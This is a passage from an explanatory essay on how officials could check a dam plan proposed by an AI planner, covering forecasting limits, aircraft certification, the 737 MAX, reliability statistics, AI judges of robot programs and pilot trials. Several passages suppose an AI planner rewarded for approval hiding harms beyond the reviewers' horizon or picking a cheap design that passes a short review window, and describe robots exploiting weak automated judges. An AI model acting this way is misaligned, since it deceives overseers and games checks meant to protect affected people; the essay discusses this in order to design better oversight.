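These results rule out a single forecasting horizon for world politics, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly, the samples were small, and only three of the countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of doing so on average, and a different decision there would have changed the scores. The specialists also succeeded only at ranking countries by risk, but someone planning a dam may need to know when a government upstream will start taking more water, and how much.

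### AI forecasters and the best humans

AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments between AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still each did better than every bot.

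The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, though, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with an old human record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute itself accepts that the estimate gets less reliable with time.

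Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters and the best AI system, had clearly beaten that price. If the superforecasters and the best AI system do equally well on these questions, that may therefore show only that both are about as good as the market.

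An approving body could still use AI forecasters for the near future. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI model can do a week of his research in half an hour. But the tournaments cover short periods. According to Metaculus, the questions in the spring tournament concerned events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody knows whether the same systems can forecast 25 years ahead, and it will take a long time to find out.

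### Whether the planner can see further

Unpredictability doesn't by itself favour the planner, because it limits the planner as well as the checker. If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days, a planner that measures the atmosphere a million times more accurately than the checker can forecast only 30 days further ahead. Neither can predict the weather in June 2045, so the planner can't have chosen the plan for its effect on that month's weather, or deliberately hidden a harmful effect there.

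Where events follow regular causes, knowledge can make a bigger difference. In the nuclear forecasts, the specialists' lead over the generalists grew from 0.05 at five years to 0.08 at 25 years. An AI planner that understands silt much better than the officials do might foresee damage to the delta decades before they could. The officials are at the greatest disadvantage between their own horizon and the planner's, where the planner may know of a harm that they can't find and they have to rely on explanations, critics and debate. Beyond both horizons, the planner can't foresee such harms either, so it has no knowledge of them to hide.

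A badly chosen cut-off can also help the planner get a poor design approved. Suppose silt fills 1% of the reservoir's original capacity every year. After 20 years the reservoir has lost a fifth of its capacity, and after 50 years half. If the officials look only at the first 20 years, a planner rewarded for approval may choose a cheap design that fills with silt, because most of the loss comes later, even though it is quite predictable. The officials should set a separate cut-off for each effect, based on how far ahead they can forecast it, rather than one for the whole plan.

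No one can certify a particular outcome further ahead than any forecaster can predict, because even the best available measurements of the present are compatible with many different futures at that distance. If the delta's health in 2100 is that hard to predict, an official who signs a statement that it will be healthy then is guessing, whoever wrote the plan. This uncertainty isn't enough to reject the dam, since leaving the river alone also has distant effects that nobody can foresee. Officials can still compare the options without agreeing on probabilities, for example by testing how each would perform in many possible futures.

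### Plans that correct themselves

An outcome can be easier to predict far ahead if something keeps correcting it. Nobody can forecast the temperature outside a house three months from now, but if the house has a working thermostat set to 20 degrees and a strong enough heater, we can predict that the living room will be close to that temperature. The thermostat measures the temperature and corrects it, so the prediction doesn't require a weather forecast.

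The formula for chaotic systems shows why this works. If errors double every 1.5 days and nobody corrects them, they grow 100-fold in ten days. If someone measures the system every day and brings the errors back to their starting size, they never grow by more than a factor of about 1.6. The corrections have to come faster than the errors grow and be strong enough to undo the growth.

Similarly, a dam's operators can't predict on which days in 2040 they will open the gates, but they may be able to predict that the water will stay below the top of the wall. Like the proof about the floodgate controller, that prediction depends on the sensors, the gates and the largest inflow, which officials can check much more easily than a 15-year weather forecast. But if an AI planner will also choose the corrections, the officials are approving its future decisions as well as its written plan, so they need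 a way to overrule it.

Corrections can also make things worse. When the operators updated their water forecast every year and the farmers responded strongly, each update caused a larger error. Long delays are another problem. Because the sensors measure only the water, the gates can keep the reservoir at the right level for decades while the delta loses its silt. Even if someone measures the delta every year, a clear trend may take 20 years to appear, and by then the dam will have held back 20 years of silt. If the builders included outlets near the base of the dam, the operators can flush some of that silt downstream. Adding such outlets to a finished dam is difficult and expensive, so the officials should ask about them before they approve the design.

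## Simulating, testing and certifying engineered designs

The dam's wall, its gates and the outlets near its base are engineered products. They are easier to check than the plan for the whole valley, because engineers know most of the physics of steel, concrete and moving water. But checking them is still harder than checking a theorem, because nobody can list in advance all the weather, wear and human error the dam will face. The same is true of airliners, and aviation authorities have spent decades working out how to check them.

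### How an airliner gets its certificate

An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design before airlines may carry passengers in it. The process takes years and runs roughly like this:

1. The authority sets general requirements, and the manufacturer turns them into detailed ones. For example, a wing must carry the largest load that engineers expect in service (the limit load) without lasting damage, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking.
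2. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each failure by its effects. This is the hazard analysis. A failure that could destroy the aircraft may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.
3. They simulate the loads, the airflow and the controls, and put pilots in cockpit simulators.
4. They test materials and components, for instance by firing dead birds into running engines.
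5. They test whole aircraft. They bend one airframe until it breaks, load another again and again to imitate decades of flights, and fly several more.
6. The authority reviews the evidence and approves the design. In the United States, it delegates much of this review to the manufacturer's own staff.
7. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults, and the authority can order repairs or ground the fleet.

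Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the engineers' models fit the real world. A floodgate that opens in nine minutes passes verification if the specification allows ten. If local floods rise too fast for a ten-minute opening, the specification is wrong, and testing the gate against it won't reveal that. The software proofs described earlier are all verification.

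Simulators need validation too. The usual method is to record the simulator's prediction for a test, run the test and compare the two. The test must use data that nobody used to tune the simulator, or a good match means little. A match also supports the simulator mainly for conditions similar to those in the test. If a model of the spillway has matched measurements at flows of up to 1,000 cubic metres per second, officials should be much less confident in its predictions at 4,000.

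### Bending a wing until it breaks

In February 2006, Airbus engineers in Toulouse pulled up the wings of a full-size A380 with hydraulic jacks. The wings had to hold at 1.5 times the limit load. One broke at about 1.45 times that load, between the inner and outer engines, when the wingtips were 7.4 metres above their normal position.

Airbus had used a computer model to design the wing to just meet the requirement, so the model was wrong by about 3%. That is very accurate for such a large structure, and Airbus presented the result as support for its model. The wing still failed the test, because the design had no strength to spare. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement, and the authorities certified the aircraft that December. When Boeing did the same test on its 777 in 1995, the wings broke at 1.54 times the limit load.

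The test gave a clear result because the load was known, the break was obvious and the specification gave a number. But it only measured how much load a new wing could take when bent once, so it couldn't have revealed cracks that take years of flying to grow. In late 2011 engineers repairing an A380 found such cracks in brackets inside its wings. Airbus traced them to its choice of aluminium alloy and to stresses from the way workers had fitted the parts together. The cracks were found by inspecting aircraft in service, before any wing failed.

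### Failures too rare to test for

Many dangerous failures happen at random and very rarely. Sampling is a poor way to estimate how often they happen, but a run of trials without any failure puts an upper limit on the rate.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n straight successes would be only 5% likely. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, that bound is about 3/n. After 300 openings of a floodgate without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, engineers would need 30,000 openings without a failure. At ten minutes each, that would take 208 days without a break, and the gate would be worn by the end.

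*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. In the US, 1.09 people die in traffic accidents per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

That is the best case, in which nobody dies. If one person dies, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, during which 96 deaths would be expected. That would take the hundred cars 400 years. A safer fleet would have to drive even farther, because deaths would be rarer and the estimate depends on counting them.

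Aviation requires much lower failure rates. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.1 million years on average to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

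One possible way around the problem is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that confirming this independence would require the tests it was supposed to replace. The same assumption has failed with hardware. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were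 meant to back each other up.

They found an exception that matters for plans with infrequent decisions. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second. If a system makes only one decision a day, and a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to about 16 months. A rule for a dam's daily water release could fit this case. But testers also have to know whether each decision was right, and a test that takes a tenth of a second has to use a simulated river.

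So when authorities accept a figure of one in a billion, engineers have calculated it rather than measured it. The calculation combines the measurable failure rates of parts with an argument about how those parts can fail together. Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that designers have to make this argument possible by keeping the number of interacting parts low and their interactions simple.

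### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since built up its mileage by carrying passengers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The data to the end of March include about three of these more serious crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the human rate, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

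Waymo made that comparison itself, but outsiders have reached a similar result with fewer miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by a US research institute that insurers fund. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers had to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, because the rules at the time made companies report scrapes that most drivers wouldn't. They could assess only Waymo, because no other company published its mileage.

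Deaths are still too rare to compare. At the national human rate, 270 million miles would include about three deaths, and even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo's record does include a fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the death still belongs in the comparison because the human rate also counts deaths in crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

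Waymo's results in Atlanta show that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. Its cars had no serious crashes there in 5.4 million miles, which the company's table lists as a 100% reduction. But the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.56 serious crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 0.23. Average human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 29% of the time.

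The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. Because the software changes every few months, no single version collects hundreds of millions of miles. Miles driven by older versions are evidence about a new one only if the update hasn't added a serious fault. To approve an update, Waymo relies on simulations, tests and a written argument that the risks are acceptable. In one such simulation, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

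Driverless cars are well suited to this kind of evidence because thousands of similar cars make similar trips every day and most mistakes do limited damage. The officials have only one dam, and the 3/n rule gives no useful bound on the failure rate after one trial.

### The assumption about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep angles the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS took the aircraft's angle from only one of the two sensors on board.

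On 29 October 2018 that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after its sensor also gave a false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In its hazard analysis, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail for no reason. It assumed that the pilots would notice within seconds and respond as they would to any runaway tail motor, a known fault with a procedure that pilots memorise. On this assumption, it rated the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rules allow a single fault to cause a major failure, so MCAS could depend on one sensor.

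Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, it simulated only the movement of the tail and not the false sensor reading that caused it. In a real MAX, that reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew therefore had to deal with several confusing faults instead of the one clear fault the simulator pilots faced, and their manual didn't explain MCAS.

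Other checks could have exposed the mistake. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic, but congressional investigators found that Boeing hadn't shared this with the FAA. Boeing later let MCAS move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. An international panel found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact, which made it hard for anyone there to see what the changes meant.

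MCAS worked as Boeing had specified, so further verification of the software would have found nothing wrong. The error was in an assumption about how pilots would respond. That assumption did so much damage because it lowered the hazard rating, which determines how strict the later checks are. If the failure had been rated catastrophic, the rules would have required a design that could survive the loss of one sensor. This is a reason for reviewers to start by testing the assumptions that excuse other parts of a plan from scrutiny. Boeing could have tested its assumption about pilots in a few days by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator and feeding it a false sensor reading without warning them.

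Monitoring in service detected the problem after the first crash. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### When AI writes programs for robots

Designs produced by AI systems raise the same problems, and there are far more of these designs to test. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories. In one example, a robot has to put a coffee pot on a stove. To test the program, someone has to decide what counts as success, build a way to detect it, and put the pot back after every attempt, whereas ordinary software usually comes with tests that its developers can run after every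 change.

The effort needed to check a program depends on what has to run. A computer can check a program's grammar almost instantly, and one attempt at the task takes seconds or minutes. But some AI-written programs create practice courses for robots, and the only real way to test a course is to train robots on it. A full run of Eurekaverse, one such system, costs about 15 dollars in language model fees and then occupies eight graphics processors for 24 hours. Writing one of these programs takes much less effort than checking it.

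An easy check can give the wrong answer. Many systems check whether a robot succeeded by showing an AI model pictures of the result. On a test called FailBench, the best of 13 such judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successful attempts and the accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether two parts really touch, none scored above 0.60.

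Li and colleagues found that, in studies that report the direction of the errors, the judges mostly err by accepting failures. These errors do the most damage when a system learns from the verdicts. In one experiment, an AI agent calibrated its own success detector on 16 attempts. The detector then accepted 699 more, 91% of which had failed, and the agent stored the results in its memory as facts. The agent's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

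AI judges can also miss a larger share of failures as the robots improve. Researchers tuned a program that places objects on a tray until its success rate rose from 67% to 97%. Before the tuning, an AI judge accepted 31% of the failures in which the object was left hanging above the tray. Afterward, it accepted 50% of them, because more of the objects hung below the rim, where the judge rarely noticed the failure. Accepted failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts. But the judge's earlier error rate no longer applied, so someone who tests an AI judge on ordinary plans may overestimate how well it does on very good ones.

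Exact rules written by people have errors too. An audit of seven simulated benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a rule that counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in the bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, and the method went from last place to first.

Few studies measure how often a program that works in simulation also works on a real robot. In one study, programs that had solved 10 tasks in simulation solved 8 of them in reality. In another, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. These results are encouraging, but both projects had built their simulations to copy the particular scene in which the robot would work. In robotic endoscopy, where a robot guides a camera into the body, a controller appeared to work when researchers tested it by replaying recorded data,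 but it then failed all 16 physical attempts, each ending in an emergency stop. After a coding agent learned from the results of real attempts, successes rose from 2 to 17 out of 21 over four versions.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging what robots do. It compares them by availability (how few resources the verdicts take, and how early and often they come) and credibility (how much a high score reveals about the task).

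| Who or what judges | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Low, since each verdict takes human effort | Closest to what people want, though people can disagree |
| A fixed rule or a proof | High, once the state of the robot and its surroundings is known | Strong if the rule and the measurements fit the task |
| A separate trained model | High | Depends on how similar the case is to its training data |
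| The robot's own confidence | Highest | Indirect, since a familiar failure can score well |

They conclude that, among the methods they reviewed, credibility generally falls as availability rises. Fixed rules are a partial exception because they can be both easy to apply and reliable in a simulator, where the position of every object is available. On a real robot, someone first has to find those positions, which takes much of the effort that the simulator saved.

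Wan and colleagues also ask how to check the judges. Most studies compare a judge's verdicts with people's on a fixed set of recordings. This may be enough if the judge only sorts recordings made without access to its scores, since occasional errors average out. But if a robot learns by trying to raise the judge's score, the judge must have no weakness that the robot can find in the process, and agreement with people on ordinary recordings doesn't show that. Wan and colleagues found no shared robotics benchmark that measures how easily different judges can be exploited in this way.

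### Designs without predecessors

Many aircraft certification tests exist because something once failed. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. A section of a Comet's cabin had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles in a test. But de Havilland had earlier tested the same section's strength at much higher pressure, which stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to cracks. The passenger aircraft hadn't had this treatment. Manufacturers now test strength and fatigue on separate airframes.

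Engineers also use a long record of failures to decide what to include in a hazard analysis, how large a safety margin to use and which simulations to trust. That record can mislead them when a new product resembles an old one only loosely. Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the 737's 1967 certificate, and based its assumption about pilots on experience with a simpler fault.

If a design has no predecessors, its hazard analysis covers only the hazards that someone has imagined. Engineers have no failure rate to start from, and they can validate their simulator for separate parts but not for the whole design. Known physics still rules out some designs, and tests of the parts rule out more. Engineers can add larger safety margins to cover the remaining uncertainty, but without a record of past performance they are guessing how large the margins should be.

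Builders have put up tens of thousands of large dams, so the dam's wall has many precedents, and engineers know from past failures to look for water seeping through the foundations and for floods that overtop the wall. But the dam's effect on this particular delta has no close precedent, and a new way of running the gates invented by an AI planner wouldn't have one either. The officials can at least limit how much of the gates' design is new. They can keep a standard controller in charge of the maximum water level and let the planner's rule choose releases only within limits that the controller enforces. This gives up some of the electricity the new rule might have produced, but keeping the water below the top of the wall then depends on equipment with a long record, and the officials don't have to judge the new rule on that point.

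## Trying the plan on a small scale first

The planner's rule for releasing water might still waste electricity or strand fish, even if a standard controller keeps it within limits. The officials can find out by running the rule for one season before they rely on it. A small trial like this before full use is called a pilot. It replaces part of the prediction with observation, so the officials don't need a world model as good as the planner's. They still have to measure what happened and predict whether full use would go the same way.

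### When a pilot is good evidence

Suppose the reservoir will flood the homes of 5,000 families, and the plan pays each family to buy land elsewhere. A charity moves 50 families first, and two years later most of them earn as much as they did before. How much this shows about the other 4,950 depends on a few things:

- **The pilot has to resemble full use.** If the 50 families volunteered, they may be younger or better connected than the rest, and the charity may have given them more help than a ministry could give 5,000.
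- **The effects have to appear in time.** Two years are enough to see whether people find work, but not whether the new fields lose their fertility after fifteen.
- **A failure has to be containable.** If the move ruins 20 families, the officials can compensate them and change the plan.

The pilot also needs a comparison group, because a good harvest might have raised incomes across the whole region whether or not people moved. If 100 families are willing to go, the officials can run a randomised controlled trial by drawing lots for which 50 go first and comparing them with the 50 still waiting. Any difference between the groups is then due to moving or to chance.

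### The phases of drug trials

Medicine has the most developed procedure for enlarging a trial step by step. After laboratory and animal tests, a new drug usually goes through these phases:

1. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take small doses that rise step by step. Doctors look for a safe range.
2. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug. Doctors look for signs that it works and for common side effects.
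3. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients receive either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment, at random. Where possible, neither they nor their doctors know which.
4. In phase 4, after approval, doctors and companies watch for harms too rare or too slow to have appeared earlier.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. According to an industry analysis of the years 2011 to 2020, 52% of drugs moved on from phase 1, 29% from phase 2 and 58% from phase 3, and regulators approved 91% of the applications that followed. At those rates, about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 are eventually approved. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but they only start trials of drugs they think are promising, so expert prediction would have been a poor substitute for the trials.

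A small trial limits harm only if the people running it wait to see the first results before continuing. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the antibody TGN1412, one about every ten minutes. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Within 90 minutes all six were seriously ill, and they later suffered multiple organ failure, though all survived. If the doctors had waited two hours after the first injection, they would probably have spared the other five. Regulators now advise giving a risky new drug to one person first.

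Drugs are also easier to pilot than most policies. Patients get the same pill after approval as in the trial, and, with some exceptions such as antibiotics, it doesn't become less effective when millions of people take it. When a programme for moving families grows, the help each family gets can change, and it can work less well because so many others are moving too.

### When someone else takes over

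Charities in Kenya had raised test scores by placing extra teachers in state primary schools on short contracts, which the school could renew if the teacher did well. The government wanted to do the same nationwide. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether it could. They randomly assigned a third of 192 schools to get a contract teacher under the charity World Vision Kenya, a third to get one under the education ministry with an identical contract, and a third to get none. The charity's programme raised scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil ahead of 57% of the comparison group, but the ministry's had no detectable effect.

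Checking only whether schools had followed the instructions would have shown little difference between the ministry's schools and the charity's. Both were equally likely to hire a teacher, and both usually put the teacher in the right class. But J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that the charity's teachers were in class 73% of the time and the ministry's 63%. Teachers' pay was two months late under the charity and three months late under the ministry.

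The size of the program may have mattered too. Four months after the trial began, under political pressure and without waiting for the results, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. The contracts were meant to make teachers' jobs depend on their work, but teachers under the ministry were then less likely to believe that theirs did. Bold and colleagues call this explanation tentative. If it is right, a pilot in 64 schools alone would have missed the problem, because so few jobs would be unlikely to have provoked a national union.

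One version, which combined higher pay with training for the parents' committees, did much better than the others. Scores rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, though only 16 schools had that combination. The government didn't use it in the national programme.

### When jobs and prices respond

Imagine a town with 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies. An agency coaches half of the job seekers, and 60 of them find work, compared with 40 of the others. The trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But the town still has only 100 jobs, so if the agency coached everyone, half would find work, the same as if it had coached nobody.

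In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured this effect in France by randomising twice. They first drew lots to decide whether 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible young job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be assigned to job placement help. They then drew lots to decide which job seekers those would be. This let them compare people without help in towns where many others had it with people in towns where nobody did.

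After eight months, people assigned to the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that the gains didn't last and came partly at the expense of other job seekers, particularly where jobs were scarce. The programme had very little net benefit. In an ordinary trial that compared people only within each town, every job taken from someone else would have counted as a success.

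The resettlement plan has the same weakness. Fifty families can buy land without noticeably raising its price, but 5,000 will push it up, and the payment that bought a farm in the pilot may no longer be enough. The officials can test for this by moving a large share of the families planned for one district and watching land prices there.

### When only the successes reach print

Officials often choose a plan because earlier trials of something similar went well. But researchers write up successes more often than failures. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared two sets of trials of nudges, small changes in how people are offered a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. In the trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In trials by two American "nudge units", which work with government agencies and kept records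 of every trial, the average was 1.4 points.

The journal trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006. A typical one could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, which implies that a result had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 2 points would reach that threshold only if chance more than doubled its measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials with no significant result were ten times less likely to be written up and published, and that the journal average would be about 3.9 points without this selection. Selection therefore accounts for (8.7 − 3.9) / (8.7 − 1.4), or about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. For example, the academic ones more often involved meeting people in person.

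Inflated results also lead people to make the next pilot too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of d in a proportion p, a trial needs roughly 16p(1 − p)/d² people in each group. In the nudge units' comparison groups, p averaged 17.3%, so a team that expects a gain of 8.7 points would recruit about 300 people per group. If the true gain is 1.4 points, that trial has about a 7% chance of a significant result, and the team would have needed about 11,700 people per group for an 80% chance.

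### No Lean Season

In northern Bangladesh, work is scarce and food is expensive each autumn before the main harvest. A programme called No Lean Season offered poor rural households a small loan, enough for one person to travel elsewhere and look for work. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in pilots in 2008 and 2014, the offer raised the share of households that sent someone by 25 to 40 percentage points. The programme then grew from a few thousand households to more than 150,000 a year. The increase was even smaller in 2017 than in 2018, when it was 12 points in the districts where the pilots had taken place and zero in the new ones.

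Mitchell and colleagues think the main problem was which households the loan officers approached. Suppose that, out of 100 households, 35 would send someone anyway, 30 would do so only with a loan, and 35 never would. If an officer has time to approach all of them, the programme adds 30 migrants. If the officer has time for only 50 and starts with the 35 that would send someone anyway, only 15 offers are left for the other 65 households. About seven of those offers reach households that a loan would persuade, so the programme adds about seven migrants instead of 30.

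Officers had a reason to work this way, because their employer judged them by the number of loans they made. Someone who was leaving anyway was a safe choice, and nobody could tell from a single loan whether it had changed anything. *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 85% of the officers had a target in 2017. The organisers dropped the targets in 2018, but only just over half of the households that were due an offer remembered getting one, and those that did were mostly the kind of people who already migrated.

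The researchers also checked whether the large number of migrants had led to competition for the same jobs, as in France. They found no sign of it, and people in neighbouring villages were slightly more likely to migrate. They could not explain why the programme failed in the new districts. These bordered the old ones and had similar incomes, schooling and histories of migration, and nothing in the survey data would have let the organisers predict the failure.

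The charity behind the programme ended it in 2019. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the decision to the poor results from 2017 and a break with the local partner over bribery allegations that an investigation couldn't confirm. The charity stressed that it wasn't claiming such subsidies don't work.

### AI tutors in different classrooms

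Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found gains of very different sizes. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, whose teachers built lessons around the tutor and had pupils use it in pairs. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial maths sessions in Tennessee, where pupils practised on the Khan Academy website and could open its AI tutor whenever they liked. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors could design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students.

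| Setting | How students got the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 12 schools, eight weeks | In lessons that teachers planned around it | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, 18 schools, two years | One click away during practice | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| 19 universities, full terms | In tools designed by each instructor | +0.26 (average per class) |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because each trial used its own tests and comparison group. The two largest gains are also uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. But the Tennessee trial shows how a tutor can fail to make a difference. The typical pupil sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the gains were about what Khan Academy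 achieves without AI.

The trial by Li and colleagues couldn't test whether the instructors' designs were what mattered, because it compared classes that used instructor-designed AI with classes that had to wait for it, and included no group with a standard chatbot. A school board might still conclude that AI tutors work when teachers decide how to use them. Li and colleagues argue for something close to this, and cite earlier studies in which students given generic chatbots did worse. The results from Sierra Leone also fit this conclusion.

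The product can also change during a trial. Google replaced the model for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and a ministry that expands the programme next year will get an even newer one.

### Designing a pilot for full use

The economist Eva Vivalt collected the results of hundreds of studies of development programmes to see how well they carry over from one place to another. In a 2020 paper, Vivalt found that someone who used one study to predict the result of another, for the same kind of programme and outcome, would typically get the direction of the effect right only about 61% of the time. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics.

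One remedy is to repeat the trial in varied places. Google plans further tutoring trials in other countries, according to *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). Another remedy is to include the conditions of full use in the pilot, as the economist John List recommends in *The Voltage Effect* (2022). Researchers usually compare no programme with the best version they can manage. List advises also testing a version with the staff, budget and supervision that the full programme would have. When he and colleagues set up a preschool near Chicago, they recruited teachers the way the local school district did, instead of hiring the best they could find.

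List also advises repeating a successful trial before expanding. Suppose we test 1,000 plans, of which 100 work. If a trial passes 80% of the working plans and 5% of the useless ones, 80 working plans and 45 useless ones will pass, so a plan that passes has a 64% chance of working. After a second independent success, the chance is about 97%. Repeating the trial doesn't help if both trials use the same exceptional staff.

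### Plans that can't have a proper pilot

**Some plans have to be carried out all at once.** On 3 September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. No town could have tried the change first, because visitors would have met the local traffic head-on. The decisive acts Yudkowsky has in mind are also of this kind. But some plans that look all-or-nothing can be carried out in stages. For example, engineers can fill a reservoir slowly and pause to check for leaks. In 1976 the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed during its first filling and killed 11 people. The main outlet wasn't ready, so the operators couldn't limit how fast the reservoir filled. By the last weeks the water was rising by about a metre a day, roughly three times as fast as planned.

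**Some plans spread by themselves.** Most genes pass to half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of them, because it copies itself onto the matching chromosome from the other parent. If the copying always works, the drive doesn't harm its carriers, and mating is random, the share of normal chromosomes is squared each generation, because only animals with two normal chromosomes pass on a normal one. A share that starts at 99% falls to 72% after five generations and 0.6% after nine. A small release of mosquitoes carrying a gene drive could therefore spread it through the whole population without anyone deciding to expand the release.

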